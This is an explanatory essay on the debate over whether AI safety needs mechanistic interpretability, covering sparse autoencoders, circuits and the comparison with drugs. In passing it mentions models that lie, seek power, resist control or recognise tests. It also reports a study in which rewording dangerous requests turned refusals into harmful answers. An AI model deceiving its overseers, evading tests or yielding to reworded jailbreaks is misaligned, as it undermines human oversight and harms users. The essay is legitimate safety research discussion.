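# Does AI safety require understanding how models work inside? Dan Hendrycks's case against mechanistic interpretability, and the replies

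## What it means to understand a model's internals

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer a trained model into parts and steps that people can understand. Many AI safety researchers have hoped that this would let developers find dangerous tendencies in a model before they cause harm. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott, who writes for the Center's newsletter, argue that years of mechanistic interpretability research have produced almost no lasting results, that its goal is probably out of reach, and that safety does not depend on reaching it. They still want researchers to look inside models, but at a higher level than single neurons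 and the connections between them.

### Why a trained model is opaque

A model's weights are numbers set during training. When the model processes an input, it uses the weights and that input to compute more numbers, called activations. A developer can print all of these numbers but usually cannot say in detail why the model gave one output rather than another, which is what researchers mean by opacity.

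Programmers write the behavior of ordinary software directly, but they don't do this for AI models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of a video-game character who speaks a line because a programmer put it there. Nobody at Anthropic writes the answers of its Claude models that way. Developers design a training process, and that process finds the model's weights.

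Reading the numbers inside a model is not enough to understand it, as a small example shows. In clock arithmetic, sums wrap round at a fixed number, so on a twelve-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. A person adds the two numbers and subtracts twelve if the total is too big. Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do sums of this kind, and it learned to do them correctly by a different method. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 29-author review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), the network had found a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

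Roughly, the strategy turns numbers into angles. On a clock with p hours, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, for a few different whole numbers k, and the network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network can do by multiplication, because

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

Wrapping round needs no extra step because a full turn leads back to the start. Someone who knows all this can find the sines and cosines in the network's weights, which anyone else would see only as a table of decimals. This is a favourable case because the network was tiny and the task has an exact mathematical description. The weights of a leading language model fill terabytes, and no formula defines a good summary of a contract.

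### Neurons, features and circuits

The neuron is the smallest unit researchers usually study. It combines numbers from earlier in the network, passes the result through a simple function and outputs a single number, its activation. Early work on image models found neurons that matched recognisable things. Amodei describes a car detector that responds when wheel detectors fire in the part of the picture below it.

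Most neurons did not correspond to a single concept. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The mixtures looked worse in language models. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. If so, researchers should look for features, which are patterns of activation that each correspond to a concept such as "Texas" or "hedging".

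Sparse autoencoders are a tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Call those activations, at some point in the model, x. The autoencoder learns a long dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, usually many more than there are neurons, and rewrites x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any one input. The training penalises errors in the reconstruction, and it also penalises using too many directions at once. The directions come without names. Researchers, or another AI model working for them, look at the texts that make f₇ large and guess what d₇ stands for. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet by this method, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

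Researchers can also turn a feature up or down while the model runs. A direction they add or subtract to do this is called a steering vector. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. In Amodei's account, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one circuit leads from the "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". When he wrote, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

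All of this is bottom-up study, which starts from the parts and works out what each one does. Top-down study starts from a property researchers care about, such as honesty. Researchers collect a model's activations on honest and dishonest statements and look for a pattern across many neurons that separates the two sets. In the simplest version, they subtract one set's average from the other's. They can use the resulting direction as a detector or a steering vector without tracing how the model computes honesty. Representation engineering, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, is top-down.

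Sharkey and colleagues count both top-down and bottom-up research as mechanistic interpretability, while Hendrycks and Hiscott use the term only for bottom-up research. A good honesty detector would therefore count as a success for mechanistic interpretability under the first definition, but for a rival field under the second.

### The dispute in 2025

The argument intensified in the spring of 2025. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had done worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, so the team decided to put less into fundamental research on them "for the moment", while keeping them as a tool. The projects it planned to turn to instead were also interpretability projects, such as interpreting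 models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. That same month, Anthropic released new work on tracing circuits, which Fortune (2025) compared to fMRI scans of human brains.

Amodei's essay appeared on 24 April, and Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reported on it the next day. Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would very likely find many kinds of fault, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability getting there within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. He also set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The goal falls years before the forecast, so it is better read as a target than as a prediction. He wanted to hurry because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

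Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, answered in a personal capacity in early May with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He called interpretability a valuable layer of defence that would still not make safeguards highly reliable, though he had once believed the stronger view himself. He wrote the post to rebut the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, then found on closer reading that Amodei had not explicitly said that. He added a note at the top admitting the mistake.

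Hendrycks and Hiscott followed on 15 May with an essay whose two versions describe the DeepMind decision differently. According to the newsletter version, DeepMind was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability, while according to the version on AI Frontiers' website (2025), DeepMind researchers were deprioritising sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind post supports the website's wording. The difference matters because a team can deprioritise one method and still pursue the same goal with others. Hendrycks and Hiscott also use Amodei's comparison to an MRI against him. An MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active during a task but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron, so they argue that an MRI for AI ought to be a top-down instrument.

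Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both since come some way toward Hendrycks and Hiscott's position. In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, whose main aim had been to understand models fully by taking them apart, now gives more weight to research that could help safety immediately or within 18 months, and to descriptions of models at other levels of abstraction. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly call this a partial vindication, but Lindsey's reasons do not vindicate them. One is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so safety work needs to look inside them more than before.

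Several of the people in this dispute have a stake in it. Hendrycks is a co-author of the paper that introduced representation engineering, so the alternative he recommends is his own research programme. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries that pay for explanations of decisions. He also uses the race between interpretability and AI capabilities to argue for export controls on chips, which he thinks could give interpretability an extra year or two. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but the DeepMind team's negative result deserves some extra weight because the team had put a lot of work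 into sparse autoencoders and was reporting against its own interest.

### Four claims about understanding

People who say that AI safety does or does not "need" interpretability may have any of four claims in mind:

- *Achievable*: people can come to understand how a large model works inside.
- *Useful*: such understanding, even if partial, makes models safer than they would otherwise be.
- *Necessary*: without it, nobody can make advanced models safe enough.
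- *Sufficient*: with it, developers would need nothing else to make them safe.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. That is a sensible definition for engineers, but under it, showing that understanding is achievable already goes a good way towards showing that it is useful. The two claims are easier to examine separately if understanding just means having a correct account of how the model works.

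Someone can therefore believe that understanding is achievable and still doubt that it is very useful. Cammarata's October 2026 essay proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern models are legible and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by his colleagues at Goodfire, tested this on an open model. It found that a second model, given a short description of a neuron, could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also start from the view that neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. Their neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, but for detecting harmful text, classifiers trained on labelled examples usually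 did better. A reader could accept all these findings and still choose the classifier. The forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues more generally that whatever one wants to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it.

Researchers still disagree about whether a model's internals can be understood at all. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

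That figure would not settle whether interpretability is useful. Smith and colleagues were pessimistic, but they thought a decent approximation of a model's computation might be enough to detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Sparse autoencoders had already helped them find misleading patterns in their own test data. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks goes further, arguing in the discussion of the DeepMind results that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

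Understanding can also be necessary without being achievable. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. That requirement holds even if nobody can explain the model, in which case lenders can't use it. The same applies to safety. Someone might think that nobody should trust a very powerful system without understanding it, and also agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that nobody ever will understand one. That person should conclude that nobody should build such a system, and would have little use for interpretability research.

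The claim that understanding a model's internals is sufficient for safety has the fewest defenders. One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Someone could accept this and still think that nobody will ever understand a model that well, or that some other safeguard would work just as well. Another commenter replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed.

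The two main essays are closer on some points than their titles suggest. Amodei holds that understanding is achievable and useful, but he expressly denies that interpretability is the only tool for reducing risk. He says it would be "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how such powerful systems work, a standard that partial understanding might meet. Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic understanding is probably not achievable and has so far been of almost no use. They say people do not need it "to make progress on safety". Amodei could accept that modest claim, since understanding could be unnecessary for making progress on safety but still necessary for making AI safe.

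## The argument that AI models are too complex to explain mechanistically

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that mechanistic interpretability has disappointed for a reason that better tools will not remove. Their argument in AI Frontiers has four premises:

- AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Such systems have emergent properties, which appear only once there are enough parts.
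- Scientists make progress on complex systems by starting from the top. Meteorologists do not trace single molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.
- An explanation that a person can grasp must be short, so it must leave out nearly all of the model.
- What it leaves out includes edge cases, which are unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. Risks often arise there.

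If this argument is right, any mechanistic explanation short enough to use will miss the cases that matter most for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott present it as an intuition rather than a proof, and rely on the field's track record to support it.

### Weather, organisms and minds

Few people dispute that large models are complex. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a model often keeps most of its behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than how they are organised. This resilience makes circuits harder to study, because if a researcher switches off one part and nothing changes, the part may have been doing nothing, or other parts may have made up for its loss.

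The comparison with weather is weaker. Meteorologists can use temperature and pressure instead of tracking molecules because one molecule of nitrogen behaves much like another, and small differences average out. The parts of a language model are not interchangeable. Swapping the "Texas" feature for the "hedging" feature makes the model's answer about Dallas wrong. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post sceptical of mechanistic work, quotes ecologists who make a similar point about ecosystems, where local interactions matter too much for averages to be enough.

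Biology is the argument's weakest example. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that biologists don't start from subatomic particles, but biologists routinely explain things by mechanism. They break a function into smaller functions, find the part that carries out each one, and test the explanation by interfering with those parts. The philosophers Kästner and Crook recommend the same strategy for AI in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They say a good explanation has several levels and need not go down to single weights. Researchers look for patterns that involve many weights and recur across the model, so there is much less to explain than the number of weights suggests.

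Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models with human minds. A driver often cannot explain why they chose one parking space over the next, and Hendrycks and Hiscott infer that it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of an AI's reasoning. But the driver has only introspection to go on, while researchers have every weight and activation, and can change any of them and run the model again. Eric Ho argues in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* that this makes models easier to understand than living things, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) says that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists. Ho's company sells interpretability, but his point about access is plainly true. It is still weak evidence that models can be explained, because researchers have to work out what their measurements mean. They have had this access since the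 first neural networks, and Hilton still thinks they understand almost nothing about top models.

*The limited upside of interpretability* also argues from computational irreducibility. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be far in the future without working through every moment before then. A computationally irreducible system allows no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what it will do is to run it. The post's author thinks advanced AI agents in complicated environments will plausibly be like this, in which case studying their circuits will not reveal in advance how they will act. A commenter replied that nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Many safety questions call for a broad prediction like this, such as whether a model would behave differently outside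 a test.

### A terabyte of weights and a kilobyte of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that all their arguments might come down to a trade-off between detail and length. A person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is about a kilobyte. For a single terabyte of weights the ratio is

10¹² bytes ÷ 10³ bytes = 10⁹,

or a billion to one. Each letter of the explanation would have to stand for a gigabyte of weights.

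Nobody has come near that ratio, but researchers have achieved a smaller one. In InceptionV1, an early image model, they traced a circuit of about 50,000 weights that detects curves. In the researchers' two-sentence description, which Kästner and Crook quote, simple edge filters build up into lines and rough curves, and these combine into curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand, following the same design, and it responded to images much as the original circuit did. At four bytes per weight, the circuit takes up 200 kilobytes. If the description takes 200 bytes, the ratio is a thousand to one.

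At that rate, a terabyte of weights would need a gigabyte of explanation, roughly a thousand long books. The arithmetic is crude, and curves are probably easier to explain than most of what a language model does. But it shows how much the argument depends on requiring an explanation to fit in a single paragraph, since people can use a library of a thousand books without memorising it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that if a paragraph could capture a model, engineers could presumably shrink the model to match, so the large model would have been unnecessary. That would follow if an explanation had to do the model's job, but it doesn't have to. "Find the state, then look up its capital" explains how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it doesn't list the fifty capitals, and nobody could answer the question with it alone. Some of a model's size comes from storing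 facts like these, which an explanation can refer to without including.

A short answer to one question need not summarise the whole model, but it is less clear whether anyone can be sure of that answer. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the aim of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, and a commenter there asked him what full understanding would mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, it is impossible, because nobody can hold that much detail in mind. If the person may look up the details for each question, they would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns their answer, which again requires knowing the whole model. Gao could settle for answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter doubted that even this would work well in practice, partly because models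 repair themselves when researchers disable a part, and did not see why anyone would still call it ambitious.

The compression argument counts heavily against using interpretability to prove a model safe, but much less against using it to find particular faults. If a researcher thinks a certain circuit makes a model lie, they can test this by switching off that small part of the model. The claim that nothing in the model will make it lie is harder to establish because it covers all of the weights.

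### Edge cases

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give good evidence in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that short descriptions lose rare cases. They made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers built by adding together about 20 features from a dictionary of 3,200. Because they had written the dictionary, they could check how much of it a sparse autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic version of the test, some features were common and others very rare. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

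The test assumes superposition, with features pointing in random directions. If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, real models may be easier to interpret. But his approach may also miss rare cases. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in an open model on every pass raised its loss, the standard measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Their descriptions of neurons are also most precise for the strongest activations. These results are encouraging for understanding what a model usually does. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, so it would hardly change if the discarded activations included one that matters only once in a million passages.

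Understanding a mechanism can also reveal edge cases that nobody had thought to test. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections to trace. In one model they studied how it closes lists. A list inside another list has to end with two brackets instead of one. They found that one part of the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If the signals add up to s and the text is n tokens (short pieces of text) long, this part computes roughly

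s ÷ n.

Another part compares the result with a threshold, and above the threshold the model writes two brackets.

If this explanation is right, the model should make two mistakes. A stray opening bracket in a comment before the list raises s, which should make the model write two brackets where it needs one. A very long list raises n, which should make it write one bracket where it needs two. Gao and colleagues tested both cases, and the model made both mistakes. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, although nobody had traced the mechanism in those models.

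Kästner and Crook give the example of a larger system, CLIP, which matches images with text. CLIP mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck a "phone" label on the apple. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and predicts others like it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore wrong if they mean that explanations always hide exceptions. But in both examples, the mistakes came from parts of the model that researchers had studied. If another part had caused a mistake, researchers could not have predicted it from the explanation.

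### Five methods that disappointed

Hendrycks and Hiscott name five methods that raised hopes and then disappointed researchers. One is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2020 paper in which the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. If a trained model and a scrambled one give the same map, the map cannot show what the model has learned. But saliency maps are not mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense. Sharkey and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work on how a model solves a whole class of problems, and put methods that explain a single decision in a different branch of interpretability.

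Hendrycks and Hiscott count feature visualisation as early mechanistic work. Researchers generate an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, then use it to guess what the neuron detects. They object that neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that the images tend to look abstract and strange unless researchers pick the best ones. Those are fair criticisms of the method on its own. The researchers who traced the curve circuit used it as a starting point, then tested the neurons on natural photographs and on artificial curves with different colours and fills. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata, who worked on that circuit, now thinks that even the famous neuron for cats and cars detected a single feature, a V shape that both have in common.

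The other language-model examples are clearly mechanistic. Researchers studying BERT, an early language model, collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and saw a clear pattern. When they used a different dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team studied Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and after months of work found a group of neurons that seemed to carry out a particular task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons did not account for the model's answers as well.

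Sparse autoencoders are the most recent case, and the evidence against them is the most detailed. Smith and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. They compared the features from sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number learned from labelled examples and adds up the results:

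score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b.

A high score means the request is probably harmful. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature worked well, even on the training data. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and it too did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder had apparently lost information that the probe needed, which is the kind of loss to expect if the compression argument is right.

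Others found similar weaknesses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on tasks that ought to favor them, such as spotting poor-quality data, and got similar results with simpler methods. They write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. Two of them also worked on the DeepMind study, so the studies are not fully independent. Korznikov and colleagues, a separate group, built autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how interpretable the features are, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing a model's knowledge. The usual tests evidently do not show whether an autoencoder has found anything real.

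The explanations of BERT and Chinchilla and the autoencoders' features all worked on the data researchers had used to find them, but less well on new data. This is better evidence for Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about edge cases than their comparisons with weather and minds. However, the linear probe, the "simple baseline" that beat the autoencoders, is also a way of looking inside the model. It drastically simplifies what happens there, yet it worked well on unfamiliar prompts.

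### How much the research has returned

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Potts answers with a list of practical gains. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method, from the same family as saliency maps, to find an image classifier that beat the best of its day. This should count as a success for the field if saliency maps count as a failure. A more strictly mechanistic example is the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If the text has contained "A B" and now reaches "A" again, they make "B" more likely. Potts says this discovery led to better state space models, an alternative design for language models.

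Potts's examples show that Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict of "roughly nonexistent" is too strong for interpretability as a whole, but it was close to the truth for safety in mid-2025. Almost all his examples are about making models work better, and he admits that he has no success story for safety. That admission is more credible because he calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas. He discusses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter users to an extreme degree in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part.

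A poor record is weaker evidence of what later methods might do, and the circuits that researchers find have become much simpler. In his post, Gao compares his team's circuits with one from 2022, which explained a simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in a text. Each head had 64 channels, making more than 1,500 in total, and the explanation left out the model's neurons. Gao's team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He notes in a footnote that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be interpretable while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. In a fairer comparison, between sparse and ordinary models that predict text equally well, Gao and colleagues found that the circuits in the sparse models were about 16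 times smaller.

### Whether the new methods reach frontier models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues say that this makes it infeasible to build a frontier model this way, or to explain one fully. They hope instead to interpret an ordinary model by linking it to a sparse one. In an early trial, they found the part of a sparse model that tracks whether text began with a single or a double quotation mark, and changed it. When they carried the change over to a linked ordinary model, which had only four layers, that model became much more likely to end the text with the other mark.

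Sparse training also seems to make individual weights readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large fraction of single weights have their own explanations in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a new model. They take a table of weights W from an existing model and approximate it as the product of two tables that consist mostly of zeros:

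W ≈ AB.

This splits the computation into many small units, each of which reads a few numbers and writes to a few others. Researchers can switch the units off one at a time to see which ones a task needs. The method worked on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, but the researchers replaced only one table in that model. They replaced all 48 of the main tables only in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and the tasks were simple, such as choosing the right pronoun.

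Researchers can already study much larger models if they accept a less complete account. Anthropic's circuit tracing works on the models it sells, though Gao and colleagues note that it does not fully explain how attention heads choose what to attend to. Cammarata extends his claim about legible neurons to models with up to trillions of parameters. In a preliminary audit of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of the cases he examined had one main function and that only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, when Anthropic rated the neurons of a tiny language model for interpretability in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. If Cammarata's estimates are right, they weaken Hendrycks and Hiscott's suggestion that models may not use human-understandable concepts at all. But knowing what each neuron responds to does not by itself explain how millions of them together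 produce an answer, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

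## Drugs, bridges and other technologies trusted without a full explanation

Doctors have prescribed many drugs without knowing how they work, and people who defend the use of opaque AI often cite this. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead compare AI to weather, biology and psychology to argue that it is hard to explain from the bottom up. The comparison with drugs supports a different claim they make, that safety does not depend on such an explanation.

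The comparison predates the present dispute. Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, pointed out that Edward Jenner developed his smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, before anyone knew that viruses existed. People accept drugs that nobody fully understands, Scherer argued, because companies must test them thoroughly first. He expected courts to demand more testing of opaque AI too, but doubted that a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration would work for AI. The philosopher Alex John London made the comparison most fully in a 2019 article on medical AI.

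### London's case for testing

London was answering the view that doctors should not rely on a diagnostic system that cannot explain its diagnoses. He argued that medicine itself often fails that standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works.

Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another case, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in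 the control group.

About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the large, late "phase III" trials fail there. Developers usually have a theory of why a drug should help, so London takes these figures to show that such theories are unreliable until someone tests them. But the figures also give AI developers reason to take less comfort from aspirin and lithium, which turned out to work. Medicine can manage without explanations partly because it rejects most of what it tests, so a regulator that applied the same argument to AI would have to be willing to reject products too.

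London's most difficult case is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved them. A hospital that used these scores to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld it from patients who depended on it. The researchers who reported the problem preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London thinks the network was right about the risk of death *under existing treatment*, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. This defence is fair, but it only helps a hospital where somebody has realised that the predictions reflect the treatment patients received, and a readable model is one way to discover that.

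London wants regulators to allow opaque systems only for tasks on which their developers have validated them, with trials against ordinary care beforehand and audits afterwards. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when an opaque system does better under those conditions, because less accurate diagnosis harms patients.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate diagnosis helps only if a doctor acts on it, and doctors may ignore a system they cannot understand. They accept that the drug examples are a powerful argument against banning opaque systems. But the examples don't show whether a system people can understand would be better. London's argument therefore weakens the claim that understanding is necessary, at least for narrow medical tasks, much more than the claim that it is useful.

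### Bridges, crash tests and calculators

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers know which properties of a site, a material and a design affect a bridge and can measure them, so they can calculate how the bridge will behave under a load before anyone builds it. He thinks explanations are a good reason for trust in a field like that, but he would rather rely on tests where causal knowledge is incomplete.

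Commenters on the forum LessWrong discussed a similar distinction in December 2023, in response to Thane Ruthenis's post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*. The post argued that the public wrongly assumes somebody understands AI models. A commenter identified in the thread only as Steven, probably the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, grouped trained models with plant cultivars and most drugs, because nobody can readily find out why they behave as they do. He put bridges, planes and the Linux kernel in a separate group, because engineers can readily find this out for them. Ruthenis replied that belonging in the same group as drugs does not make AI as safe as they are. Another commenter argued in support that a drug endangers only the people who take it and a new plant variety will not resist control in unfamiliar ways, but an AI smarter than people might.

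*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts modern AIs with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's builders could have said what every number inside it meant, whereas interpretability researchers are like biochemists taking apart something they did not design. Yudkowsky and Soares find this lack of understanding alarming, while London would see it as a reason to test more carefully.

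Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues doubt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that tests can show a model is safe without a theory of what makes it fail. They point out that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at any lower speed. Engineers can say this because they know what causes the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory for using a model's safe responses to some prompts to predict its safety on others. Stanovsky and colleagues gave 11 language models 160 dangerous requests, each worded in 20 ways with the same meaning. Changes as small as switching to capital letters sometimes turned a refusal into a dangerous answer. For most models the safety score varied by at least 5% between wordings, and for one by as much as 20%. The models were fairly small, so the figures may not hold for the best current ones.

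Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a calculator that looks up every answer in a huge table of unknown origin. It gets 120 test sums right. Worden argues that this is no reason to trust it with any other sum, because nobody has a theory that connects one entry in the table to the next.

That claim is too strong. If someone picks the 120 sums at random from those people will actually need, 120 right answers are good evidence that the calculator gets at least 97% of the sums people need right, even without a theory of the table. But Worden has a point about kinds of sums that nobody sampled, because a theory can extend a result to cases unlike those tested, and random sampling cannot. Worden himself allows that using a neural network for specialist diagnosis may be justifiable if it does better than doctors in the same circumstances.

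### When a trial justifies trust

A drug trial validates a molecule only at a certain dose, for certain patients and with a certain outcome, as Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) explain in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, their study of London's comparison. The further a doctor departs from those conditions, the less the trial supports the prescription. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to specify the equivalent conditions for machine learning systems, including the intended use, the users, the data and the measures of success.

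Most of the conditions below come from this and from London's demand for later audits. Drugs meet the last condition automatically, because a pill cannot detect that it is in a trial.

| Condition | Diagnostic model for one disease | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same | Yes, if the developer freezes it | Rarely, since models, tools and instructions keep changing |
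| It has a defined use | Yes | No, users give it tasks that nobody listed in advance |
| Test cases resemble later ones | Often, if the data come from many hospitals | Hard to establish for such varied tasks |
| Testers can measure the outcome | Yes, patients have the disease or they don't | For some tasks, but harder for long projects and delayed harms |
| Someone monitors it after release | Yes, by checking it against later diagnoses | Partly, though some harms may be irreversible |
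| It behaves the same when tested | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Not reliably, since some models can recognise tests |

Even a narrow model can fail to meet these conditions. Ratti and Zuchowski describe systems that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but had partly learned differences in how hospitals positioned their patients. Testing the systems on X-rays from other hospitals could have exposed the fault without anyone tracing a circuit, but testing them on more X-rays from the same hospitals would not have.

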